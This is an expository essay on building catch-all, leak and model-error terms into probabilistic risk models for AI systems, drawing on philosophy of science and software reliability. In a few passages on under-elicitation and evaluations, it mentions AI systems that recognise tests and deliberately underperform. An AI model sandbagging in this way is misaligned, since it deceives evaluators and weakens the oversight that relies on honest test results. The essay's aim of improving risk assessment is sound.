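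All these leaks assume that the rest of the network is sound, so doubt about its structure needs a term of its own.

### Leaks that rise with capability

A fixed leak gives a simple chatbot the same remainder as the most capable system available. This is implausible because a more generally capable system probably has more ways to cause harm. But the leak should not fall to zero for a system with low scores.

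The same problem arises in educational software that uses a Bayesian network to infer a pupil's skills from test answers. Without a leak, the network predicts that a pupil who lacks every listed skill will get every answer wrong. *Modelling Assessment Rubrics through Bayesian Networks* (2022) avoids this with a leak that represents the chance of guessing correctly. In an AI risk model, the leak would represent the chance that a system with low scores on every indicator can still do something dangerous.

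A system with low test scores may still have dangerous capabilities, because tests can establish only a lower bound on what it can do. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that failing to demonstrate a capability does not prove that the system lacks it, and that testers often cannot tell whether they have tried hard enough.

One simple formula for a leak that rises with general capability is:

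λ = 1 − e^−(a + bc)

Here c is a measure of general capability between 0 and 1, such as an average over many unrelated tests. The constant a sets the leak for the weakest system, and b sets how quickly the leak rises with c. With invented values of 0.002 for a and 0.008 for b, the leak is about 0.002 for the weakest system and 0.010 for the strongest. In the running example, the total would rise from 0.0218 to 0.0296 even if the three listed pathways stayed the same. If the tests behind c became saturated, the leak would stop rising, so they need to be replaced regularly with harder ones.

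Combinations of capabilities are another reason to expect the remainder to grow. Ten capabilities form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. Most pairs are probably harmless, but the number to check grows much faster than the number of capabilities. For this reason, Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors examine pairs of a system's characteristics. There are too many combinations of three or more to check one by one, so for those they recommend collecting known and imagined threats.

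Some harms should become less likely as systems improve. Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish harm caused by a system doing something dangerous well from harm caused by errors and blind spots. A better system may make fewer errors, although people may also trust it with more important work. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the larger harms to come from competence. This view supports a leak that rises with capability in a model of catastrophic misuse, but the same formula could be wrong for a model of medical mistakes.

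### Attackers and damage

The leaks so far all concern probabilities. SaferAI also estimates the number of attackers, their attempts per year and the damage from each success, and an unmeasured capability could increase any of these. These quantities have no natural upper limit, so the OR formula does not fit them, and a modeller has to add an amount instead.

Suppose 100 groups each make two attempts a year, each attempt has a 0.01 probability of success, and each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $2 million a year. The table shows how three possible omissions would change it, one at a time:

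| Omission | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|
| None | $2 million |
| 50 more groups of attackers | $3 million |
| A leak of 0.01 on the probability of success | $4 million |
| One success in 100 causes $1 billion of damage | $22 million |

These invented numbers show why a leak on the probability of success may miss most of the remainder. The model can leave out attackers of an unfamiliar kind, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Rare disasters can also dominate the average even when the model has the right number of attacks and successes.

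Kaplan and Garrick object to reducing risk to probability multiplied by consequence, because a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can have the same product. On their approach, the "other" row needs a range of possible consequences as well as a probability. An analyst who added only the $20 million difference to the expected damage would hide that almost all of it comes from a small chance of losing $1 billion.

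### Building the catch-all from stages

The leak of 0.01 in the running example is arbitrary. A modeller could derive a value from a belief about the total risk by subtracting the known part, or could build it up from smaller estimates. For the second approach, Wisakanto and colleagues provide a formula with three stages, which Murray and colleagues quote:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

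They propose it for scenarios that an assessor has already described. To use it for a catch-all, the modeller has to change the first stage to the probability that the system has at least one dangerous capability that no indicator tracks. The second stage should include harmful actions by AI agents that nobody instructed to cause harm. If the three probabilities are 0.25, 0.4 and 0.1, the catch-all probability is their product, 0.01.

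The phrase "at least one" matters because an expert might think of a single capability when there are several. If there are five, each with an independent 0.01 probability of leading to harm, the probability that at least one of them does is about 0.049.

Known pathways provide little evidence about the first stage, because tests of listed capabilities do not directly measure unlisted ones. They are more useful for the second stage, because the number of criminal groups, their motives and how quickly they adopt new tools probably depend only partly on which capability becomes available. SaferAI's estimates of attackers and attempts could therefore serve as a starting point. These estimates may be too high if attackers do not know the capability exists, and too low if it attracts people who had never attempted an attack. They also provide no evidence about agents that act without instructions.

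For the third stage, modelers can use evidence from a listed attack wherever an unlisted one would share its steps. A thief who enters a network by an unknown method still has to find valuable data and get it out, and backups limit the damage from ransomware however it arrived. Practical obstacles can also be larger than forecasters expect, as they were in the laboratory trial. But defenders design many protections against known methods, so an estimate taken from familiar attacks may be too low for unfamiliar ones.

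Wisakanto and colleagues prefer broad bands to exact probabilities for unprecedented events, because exact numbers suggest more knowledge than anyone has. The following ranges are invented, but they illustrate what happens when a modeller applies this idea to the catch-all:

| Stage | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| The system has a dangerous capability that no indicator tracks | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| It leads to misuse or harmful action within a year | 0.2 | 0.8 |
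| The stated harm follows | 0.01 | 0.3 |

Multiplying the low values gives 0.0002, and multiplying the high values gives 0.12. With the known risk included, the total lies between 0.0201 and 0.137. These extremes assume that all three estimates are wrong in the same direction, so the most plausible totals cover a narrower range. The threshold of 0.03 is still well inside that narrower range, so the modeller cannot tell whether the system should pass.

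The third stage contributes most to the width of the range, and it is one of the two stages where evidence from known attacks helps. If such evidence fixed its value at 0.1, the total would lie between 0.0218 and 0.0591, so the system could still fail. To pass, the developer would have to show that the probability of an unmeasured dangerous capability was below about 0.13, unless it also had evidence that the probability of misuse was below 0.8.

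## Can a hypothesis nobody has stated have a probability?

In the invented example, the developer had to show that the system probably had no dangerous capability beyond those its indicators track. Some of the untracked capabilities have a name and lack only a test. For the rest, the developer needs a probability for a hypothesis whose only content is "something else", and a way to revise that probability when test results arrive. Philosophers and statisticians have argued since at least the 1960s about whether anyone can supply either.

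The difficulty comes from Bayes' theorem. If H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence, then:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

Statisticians call P(E given H) the *likelihood*. The denominator, P(E), is the probability of the evidence. To calculate it, an analyst multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability (its probability before the evidence) by its likelihood and adds the results. The sum is correct only if the hypotheses exclude one another and cover every possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, so a missing competitor makes the remaining hypotheses look better supported than they are.

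The statistician G. A. Barnard objected in a 1962 discussion, reproduced in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), that nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain some data. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed to remedy this in 1970 by adding a *catch-all hypothesis*, the claim that none of the stated hypotheses is true. This completes the list by definition, as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row does for accidents. But Shimony advised against giving the catch-all a numerical probability, according to Wenmackers and Romeijn's *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016).

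### The missing likelihood

The reason for his caution is an argument that many later philosophers repeat in some form:

1. To update on evidence, an analyst needs the likelihood of every hypothesis.
2. A stated hypothesis supplies a likelihood because its content implies what to expect.
3. The catch-all has no content except that the stated hypotheses are false.
4. The catch-all therefore supplies no likelihood.
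5. Every hypothesis shares the denominator P(E), so without that likelihood the analyst cannot calculate the updated probability of any of them.

The same problem arises in capability evaluations. Suppose for simplicity that every dangerous capability anyone has named has a test. Before testing, a developer assigns 0.5 to "the system has no dangerous capability", 0.2 to "it has only named ones" and 0.3 to the catch-all, "it has at least one that nobody has named". The tests then find nothing. The developer had given this result a probability of 0.95 if the system is harmless, allowing for false alarms, and 0.1 if it has only named dangerous capabilities. To update, the developer also needs the probability of this result if the catch-all is true. The table shows how much the update depends on that probability.

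| Likelihood of a clean result under the catch-all | No dangerous capability | Only named ones | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.609 | 0.026 | 0.365 |
| 0.50 | 0.736 | 0.031 | 0.233 |
| 0.10 | 0.905 | 0.038 | 0.057 |

A likelihood of 0.95 means the tests would almost never detect the unnamed skill. The clean result then raises the catch-all from 0.3 to 0.365, because it lowers the probability of the named capabilities and the other two hypotheses share what they lose. To bring the catch-all below the 0.13 that the developer needed in the worst case for misuse, the likelihood would have to be below about 0.25, so the tests would have to catch about three out of four dangerous skills that nobody designed them to catch. Tests of single agents would probably not have detected the coordination among OpenAI's agents at that rate.

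### Comparing only the stated hypotheses

De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* quotes a 1990 essay in which the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon argues that the catch-all is not a genuine hypothesis and that nobody needs to calculate its probability. Scientists can compare the stated hypotheses with one another, because P(E) cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. In the example, "no dangerous capability" starts out 2.5 times as probable as "only named ones", and after the clean result it is 23.75 times as probable in every row of the table.

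That is enough for a scientist choosing between two theories, but not for a developer whose risk threshold applies to the probability of harm itself. The ratio of 23.75 is compatible with a catch-all probability of 0.057 or 0.365.

Leaving out the catch-all can also distort the comparison between the stated hypotheses and the evidence. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) shows this with an urn of 10¹⁵ balls. Coin flips have decided which of 26 theories about its contents is true. Theory A has a probability of about 0.5, theory B about 0.25, and so on down to theory Z, with about 1.5 in 100 million. Under theory A, every ball is labelled A except one, which is labelled Z. Theories B to Y follow the same pattern with their own letters, and under theory Z every ball is labelled Z.

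Someone draws a Z ball. An analyst who has dropped the least probable theories will leave theory A's probability at 0.5, since the draw was equally unlikely under all the remaining theories. If the analyst includes theory Z, theory A's probability falls to about 3 in 100 million. (The paper prints a figure ten times as high, but its inputs give this one.) Fitelson and Thomason conclude that an analyst may ignore unknown theories only if the evidence is reasonably probable under at least one known theory, or if it is certain that no unknown theory makes the evidence very probable.

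A clean evaluation meets their first condition, because a harmless system would usually produce one. If the catch-all starts at 0.01 and the other two hypotheses keep their ratio, the clean result can raise it to at most about 0.014. A surprising result can raise it much further. If the logs of an evaluation contain something that has a probability of 0.0001 under each stated hypothesis and 0.5 under the catch-all, the catch-all rises from 0.01 to 0.98.

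However, the condition concerns what to believe about the stated hypotheses, and a developer has another reason to keep the catch-all. Giving the catch-all a probability of 0.01 hardly affects how the stated hypotheses rank. But if the unnamed capability would almost certainly lead to the harm, it adds about 0.01 to the risk of that harm, which is a third of a 0.03 risk threshold.

### What anyone can know about "something else"

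De Canson disputes the inference that a catch-all has no likelihood because it has no content. Someone who receives a wrapped book may think of only two possibilities, a novel or a collection of poems. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to expect something else, without being able to say what. It can also be hard to assign a probability to a stated hypothesis. A layperson may understand neither of two rival theories in physics, and even an expert may not know which the evidence favours. De Canson concludes that this difficulty comes in degrees and is not peculiar to catch-alls.

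This argument refutes the claim that a catch-all can never have a probability, but it doesn't show that there is good evidence in any particular case. The book recipient knows the giver's taste, and a modeller needs comparable knowledge about capabilities.

The history of science is one possible source. De Canson quotes Henri Poincaré's description of theories piling up in ruins, each abandoned after a few years of favour. In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists had repeatedly failed to think of the alternatives that later replaced their theories, although the evidence of the time supported those alternatives too. He called these *unconceived alternatives*, and inferred that today's scientists are probably missing some as well.

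One objection is that the past may be a poor guide, because many more scientists now search with much better instruments. Another is that historians remember the theories that fell more readily than the many modest claims that survived. The argument also needs changing before it applies to AI, because a new fundamental theory usually replaces an old one, whereas a new capability adds to those already on the list. The history of AI does include surprising capabilities. For example, people discovered only after OpenAI had released the language model GPT-3 that it solved many more reasoning problems when prompted to work step by step. Such cases show that the catch-all should be above zero, but most surprising behaviours are not dangerous, and a list of surprises omits the capabilities that people looked for and failed to find.

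A modeller can also give the catch-all just enough content to supply a likelihood. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) does this for a debate in physics. For each piece of evidence that the favoured theories explain, it adds the hypothesis that some other viable theory explains it. This hypothesis has a likelihood even if nobody describes the other theory, because that theory explains the evidence by definition.

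The same method works for the clean evaluation. The developer can split the catch-all into unnamed capabilities that the tests would probably reveal and those they would probably miss. If the likelihood of a clean result is 0.1 for the first group and 0.95 for the second, and each group has half of the prior probability, the catch-all's likelihood is 0.525. Someone still has to judge how much of the prior probability belongs to the second group, so the split adds no evidence. But testers have experience relevant to that judgment, because it is about the tests. They could, for example, check how often earlier evaluations missed a skill that users later discovered.

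*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) offers a more radical solution. It starts with a class so large that it already contains every reasonable hypothesis, so no hypothesis is ever new. Each hypothesis H receives a prior of 2^−K(H), where K(H) is the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, so simpler hypotheses start with more probability. However, no general procedure can calculate K, and a risk modeller still cannot assess a capability that nobody has described.

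The catch-all may also lack a definite meaning. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, point out that "none of the above" makes sense only relative to some complete set of possibilities, which a person with limited awareness cannot survey. They concede that this objection may rule out too much, since people have beliefs about many things they cannot spell out. The objection is also less serious for a risk model than for a theory of the universe. "Some other capability that could cause an epidemic" has a fairly clear boundary because it defines the harm, though not the capability.

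### Taking new hypotheses out of the reserve

A catch-all also leaves room for later discoveries, which is necessary because updating can never raise a probability from zero. The philosopher John Earman described in 1992 how an analyst can "shave" probability off the catch-all for each newly formulated hypothesis and leave the probabilities of the older hypotheses unchanged.

Earman was dissatisfied with this procedure, partly because it may give late hypotheses too little probability. If the catch-all starts at 0.3 and each new hypothesis takes half of what is left, the fifth starts at about 0.009 only because people thought of it late. He also doubted that shaving describes scientific revolutions, in which a new theory changes how people understand the old ones.

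Wenmackers and Romeijn try to allow for undiscovered hypotheses without giving them a numerical probability, an approach they call open-minded Bayesianism. In its "silent" version, the analyst calculates every probability assuming that one of the stated hypotheses is true, and says nothing about the catch-all. In the "vocal" version, the catch-all has an unknown prior τ and an unknown likelihood, both left as symbols in the equations, and the priors of the stated hypotheses are multiplied by 1 − τ. They recommend using the silent version normally and switching to the vocal version whenever a new hypothesis appears.

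Their example is a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20 percent chance in a careless one. All five tests are positive. If both hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, "careless" is now more than three million times as probable as "careful". But five positives had a probability of only 0.00032 even in a careless kitchen, so she begins to suspect that her test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive. If she gives this hypothesis the same prior as the others, it is 3,125 times as probable as "careless".

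That comparison depends on a prior she chose after seeing the results. If she thought contaminated strips were 100 times rarer than careless kitchens, the ratio would be about 31. She could also have invented a stranger explanation that fitted the results just as well. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the proposal loses a standard Bayesian guarantee that, with enough data, an analyst's predictions will come to match those of the true hypothesis. The guarantee can fail if the analyst keeps adding false hypotheses tailored to past data. The paper's alternative restores a version of it by not letting old data favour a new hypothesis. Evaluators can follow the same principle by running fresh tests for a capability they began to suspect after reading the logs.

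Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their approach yields only conditional beliefs. A developer could learn from it that the risk is 0.02 if the list of pathways is complete, but a risk model without a catch-all already provides that estimate.

### Keeping the old ratios

All these proposals need a rule for what happens to the old hypotheses when a new one arrives. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed one in 2013 and called it *reverse Bayesianism*. If A and B are two old hypotheses that exclude each other, P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it, then:

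P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Suppose a filmgoer thinks that tonight's film is twice as likely to be in German as in French, and has only considered that it might be a thriller or a comedy. If the filmgoer then realises that it might be a drama instead, this seems to be no reason to change the ratio between the probabilities of German and French.

Steele and Stefánsson accept the rule for cases like this one but reject it as a general requirement. In one counterexample, you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, entering your best friend's house, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise birthday party. This new possibility makes an affair less probable relative to an ordinary warm friendship, so the ratio between the two old possibilities changes. The rule can also fail when a discovery only divides the old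 possibilities more finely. Our filmgoer might realise that films differ in how difficult their language is, and guess that this cinema's owner prefers simple language. Thrillers tend to use simple language, so the filmgoer would become more confident that the film is a thriller.

AI evaluations provide a similar case. Suppose the newly named capability is recognising a test and deliberately failing it. A clean result is then weaker evidence than the developer thought. If the probability of a clean result from a system with named dangerous capabilities rises from 0.1 to 0.5, "no dangerous capability" falls from 23.75 times as probable as "only named ones" to 4.75 times. The discovery changes the ratio between two old hypotheses because it changes how probable the old evidence is under one of them.

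A defender could say that the ratios survive the discovery and change only in a separate step of ordinary learning. Steele and Stefánsson find this division artificial. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process differently. A person first revises the set of possibilities and then extends their beliefs to it. He argues that philosophers need a theory of the first stage before they can state a rule for the second. Schipper (2025) suggests in a preliminary note that someone with slight doubts about their prior may drop it altogether after a discovery. On each view, a risk modeller should check whether a discovery changes the meaning of earlier test results before carrying the old ratios over.

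Even where reverse Bayesianism holds, it does not fully determine the new probabilities, as Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) note in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), which studies a related rule, reports that almost no guidance remains when a discovery adds a whole new dimension to the possibilities. Discovering that agents can coordinate arguably adds such a dimension, because any capability on a developer's list might belong to one agent or to hundreds working together.

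### Should a discovery shrink the reserve?

Before the clean evaluation, the developer gave the two stated hypotheses probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and the catch-all 0.3. If researchers then name a new dangerous capability that nobody has checked for in this system, the developer might follow Earman's procedure and move 0.1 from the catch-all to the hypothesis that the system has it. That leaves 0.2 in the catch-all. The first two hypotheses keep their probabilities, so their ratio stays at 2.5.

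This treats the discovery as a relabelling, but the discovery may also be evidence, as with a leak, that the list is incomplete. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, whose model Steele and Stefánsson mention, base the probability of a catch-all on a person's past experience of limited awareness.

To see how the two effects combine, suppose the developer considers it equally likely that the list is nearly complete or badly incomplete. The probability that the system has an unnamed dangerous capability is 0.1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, which averages to the original 0.3. Suppose also that researchers are four times as likely to make such a discovery if the list is badly incomplete than if it is nearly complete. The discovery then raises the probability that the list is badly incomplete from 0.5 to 0.8, and the probability that the system has a dangerous capability that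 was unnamed beforehand from 0.30 to 0.42. As before, a third of this goes to the new hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Before | Relabelling only | Also evidence about the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Only those named before | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| The new one, but none still unnamed | – | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| At least one still unnamed | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

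The reserve hardly shrinks, and it would grow if the discovery were more than seven times as likely with a badly incomplete list. The ratio stays at 2.5 in both columns, so we cannot use reverse Bayesianism to choose between them.

How surprising a discovery is should therefore depend on how it happened. If a team has searched for a year and found only one minor variation on a known skill, the list is probably fairly complete, and the reserve should shrink. If a serious capability is first discovered through an accident, as coordination was in the attack on Hugging Face, the search has probably been poor. Statistical methods for estimating unseen kinds from the record of discoveries make this reasoning more precise.

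The 0.3 is the probability that an unnamed dangerous capability exists, so the developer has to multiply it by the earlier probabilities of misuse (0.4) and harm (0.1). This gives a catch-all probability of harm of 0.012, and a total of 0.0316 when combined with the known risk of 0.0199. Relabelling part of the reserve as a named capability leaves this total unchanged, provided that the developer adds a pathway for that capability. If they shrink the reserve but forget the pathway, the total falls to 0.0277, below the threshold of 0.03, and the system passes by mistake. If the discovery is also evidence that the list is less complete than assumed, the correct total rises to 0.0363.

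### Belief, reserve or policy

Two developers may both write down a catch-all probability of 0.01 and mean different things by it. One may mean a degree of belief, which has to change with the evidence. That developer should be able to name a test result that would lower the probability and a discovery that would raise it, and should be as willing to act on it as on any other probability in the model. De Canson's argument shows that such a belief can be reasonable, but how good it is depends on what the developer knows about the tests and about past surprises.

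The number may also be a bookkeeping reserve that keeps the probabilities of the stated hypotheses from adding up to 1 and leaves room for new ones. Almost any positive value works, and Wenmackers and Romeijn use a symbol instead of a number. The leak of 0.01 in the running example began as an arbitrary value. Comparing the resulting total of 0.0297 with a threshold of 0.03 treats the 0.01 as a belief, although nobody has given a reason to prefer it to 0.005 or 0.02.

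Finally, a regulator might require every developer to add a catch-all probability of 0.01, whatever the developer believes. This is a policy choice, to be judged by its consequences, such as how many safe systems it would hold back and how many dangerous ones it would stop. An evaluation that finds nothing dangerous should not automatically lower this number, since the regulator may have chosen it because such evaluations reveal little about unnamed capabilities. A developer that publishes a catch-all probability should therefore state who can change it and on what evidence.

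## What if the whole model is wrong?

A catch-all probability covers only what is missing from the list, so a developer can set a generous one and still get the risk badly wrong if the calculation for the listed pathways is faulty. In the invented example, the developer multiplies 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to get the probability of the first pathway. The 0.2 may come from a test in which the AI system did not show its full ability, two steps may depend on each other in a way the network leaves out, or someone may have mistyped a number. Adding a pathway would not correct these errors. A *model-error term* allows for them by combining the probability that the risk model is unsound with the risk if it is.

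The formula appears in the work of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who were writing about catastrophes to which scientists assign very low probabilities. If X is the harm and A is the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The reader's total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

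In the running example, suppose the developer's model has a 10 percent chance of being unsound and the risk is 0.10 if it is:

0.9 × 0.0199 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.0279

The system still passes the risk threshold of 0.03. It would fail if the risk under an unsound model were above about 0.12.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues look for flaws in the background theory, the specific model and the calculations. In an AI risk model, the theory might include the assumption that every attack has a human attacker behind it. The specific model is the choice of steps and how they combine, and the calculations include the simulation code.

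Evidence from other fields gives a rough idea of how often expert work goes wrong. One analysis of biomedical research estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7.

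None of these rates is a good estimate of the chance that an AI risk model is unsound. Retractions miss many serious flaws, and most of the statistical errors were rounding or copying mistakes that need not change a conclusion. AI risk models are also newer than biomedical research, and there are few outcomes to check them against. Nobody has measured the chance for AI risk models, but 10 percent is plausible for one whose results can differ tenfold depending on who supplies the estimates.

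### The collider case

The main test case in *Probing the Improbable* is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. In 1999, physicists studied whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York could produce a particle that would convert ordinary matter into a form called strange matter. They put the probability below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times their estimate.

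The safety case was flawed because it relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, that this is weak evidence, because nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was stronger because it used several arguments, each of which matters only if the previous one fails. Physicists argued that any black holes the collider made would evaporate. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes from natural collisions would already have done visible damage. If they could lose their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers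 can still see.

Ord and colleagues still thought the safety case incomplete. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the risk of disaster from a flawed safety case has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent, and nobody had justified such a figure. Some physicists were much more confident. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the black-hole analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument is reliable enough to justify believing a number that small, even if a calculation produces it.

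### The risk if the model is unsound

Ord and colleagues call the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed the hardest part of the formula to estimate. A person can know that an argument is unsound without knowing what is true instead. For the New York collider, correcting the flaw produced a lower limit on the risk.

A critic could therefore say that model error is as likely to reduce the risk as to increase it. Ord and colleagues reply that when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. This reply is convincing for colliders but much weaker for the running example, where the known risk is about 0.02. If the model is unsound because the experts overestimated how much AI helps attackers, the risk might be only 0.005, and the total would fall to 0.0184.

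Another objection is that applying the formula would rule out every action, since even the argument that dropping a pencil is harmless could be flawed. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause disaster. A developer cannot use that answer to dismiss model error, because a capable AI system could plausibly cause harm.

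One way to choose the missing number is to ask what the developer would have believed without the model, for example from forecasters who had not seen it. Another is to divide the 10 percent chance of unsoundness into kinds of fault. These values are invented:

| Fault | Probability | Risk if present | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip in the data or arithmetic | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Tests that understate the system's abilities | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
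| A mistaken picture of how the harm happens | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.005 |

The contributions add up to 0.010, the same as before. Half of this comes from a fault with a probability of only 1 percent, and the 0.50 it is multiplied by is little more than a guess. The published error rates are mostly about slips, which contribute least.

### Assuming the worst

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a method that avoids guessing the risk under an unsound model. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who will state only one belief: with confidence 1 − x, the probability of failure is at most y. The most pessimistic reading puts the probability of failure exactly at y if the claim is true and at 1 if it is false. The probability of failure is then at most:

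(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy

Suppose the developer is 95 percent confident that the yearly probability of harm is at most 0.02. This guarantees only that the total probability is at most 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.069, more than twice the threshold. The 5 percent doubt enters the calculation just as a leak term of 0.05 would. To guarantee a total below 0.03, the developer would need almost 99 percent confidence.

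The doubt here is about the claim, while the formula of Ord and colleagues deals with doubt about the argument for it. A claim can be true even if the argument for it is bad, so a 10 percent chance that the model is unsound doesn't necessarily mean a 10 percent chance that the risk is above 0.02.

The guaranteed total can't be smaller than the doubt, so guaranteeing a very small probability requires extreme confidence. Bishop and colleagues describe the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Its software protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, but a review found that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable. Some people apparently reasoned that if they were fairly confident of the stricter figure, they could treat the looser one as certain. By the formula, guaranteeing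 the looser figure would take 99.91 percent confidence in the stricter one. Guaranteeing the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would require a doubt of less than one in a billion.

### What more evidence adds

The worst case becomes less severe if the developer can state a second belief. Suppose they are also 99 percent confident that the yearly probability is at most 0.2. The worst case then puts 0.95 of their belief at 0.02, 0.04 at 0.2 and only 0.01 at certain harm, so the overall yearly probability is 0.037 instead of 0.069. Statisticians call an incomplete description of someone's beliefs a *partial prior*. As a partial prior becomes more detailed, the worst case approaches the answer from a full prior.

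Seeing the system operate without failure helps even more, because a system that nearly always fails would soon do so. Bishop and colleagues calculate the worst case for an expert who starts out 99 percent confident that software fails on at most 0.05 percent of demands. They also consider an expert who shares that confidence and gives the software a 50 percent chance of being perfect.

| Demands without failure | Worst case | Worst case with a 50% chance of perfection |
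|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0102 |
| 10 | 0.00085 | 0.00060 |
| 50 | 0.00057 | 0.00032 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00019 |

Unless perfection is possible, no amount of success can bring the worst case below the original 0.0005. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues restrict perfection to software simple enough that it might never fail in a specific environment. A general-purpose AI system does not fit that description.

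Caution also requires more testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give an example in which an assessor with a full prior needs 4,602 successful demands to support a reliability claim. An assessor who states only how likely the failure rate is to lie in each of three ranges needs roughly 39,000 to 47,000, depending on the ranges.

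In the running example, the method of Bishop and colleagues lowers the worst case from 0.069 to 0.033 after one year without harm and to 0.027 after two. The system would then pass. But the developer has to decide before release, when it has no harm-free years to count. The calculation also assumes that every year carries the same risk, but attackers may take time to discover what a system can do. Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence between tests can change the answer significantly.

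### One fault behind many estimates

Faults that affect many estimates at once deserve extra attention. The clearest example is under-elicitation, which happens when testers make too little effort or the system deliberately underperforms. Murray and colleagues predicted that under-elicitation would matter more than every other quantity, and the running example tests that prediction.

Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the tests were too weak, and that in this case all three pathways are five times as likely as the model says. The risk is then 0.0969, and the total becomes:

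0.8 × 0.0199 + 0.2 × 0.0969 = 0.0353

Doubling the chance of weak tests to 0.4 raises the total to 0.0507, so the system now fails. Doubling the largest pathway instead would have a slightly bigger effect, because that pathway makes up half of the known risk. In a model with dozens of pathways, no single one would have so much influence, but weak tests would still affect them all.

The prediction also depends on how much the tests miss. If better testing would raise each pathway's probability by only a fifth, a 0.2 chance that the tests are weak raises the total only from 0.0199 to 0.0207. In practice, tests can miss a lot. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an observation by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that systems which fail a task without tools often succeed when testers give them better support.

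Testers can check their methods on a reference system known to have the capability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that a clean result is evidence only if the method distinguishes systems with the capability from those without it. If a method gives a positive result for 90 percent of capable systems and 5 percent of incapable ones, a clean result is 9.5 times as likely from an incapable system. If it gives a positive result for 90 percent of both, a clean result is not evidence either way. The check overstates the method's reliability if the system under test recognises evaluations and behaves differently in them. Testers also cannot run the check for a capability nobody has named, because they cannot choose a reference system.

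A shared fault also limits the value of a second opinion. If two models each have a 0.1 chance of being unsound, and they fail independently, the chance that both are unsound is 0.01. But if half of the doubt about each comes from the same weak tests, the chance that both are unsound is about 0.053. In that case, a second team that uses the same benchmark scores removes only about half of the doubt.

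### Counting the same doubt twice

A modeller who uses both a leak term and a model-error term can easily charge for one worry twice. In the running example, a leak of 0.01 gives a total of 0.0297, and a model-error term alone gives 0.0279. The system passes either way. With both, it fails:

0.9 × 0.0297 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.0367

This total is right only if the two terms cover different doubts. If the developer gave the model a 10 percent chance of being unsound mainly because pathways might be missing, the leak already covers that possibility. If half of the 10 percent was about missing pathways, removing that half leaves a total of 0.0332. If all of it was, the model-error term should be dropped, and the total returns to 0.0297.

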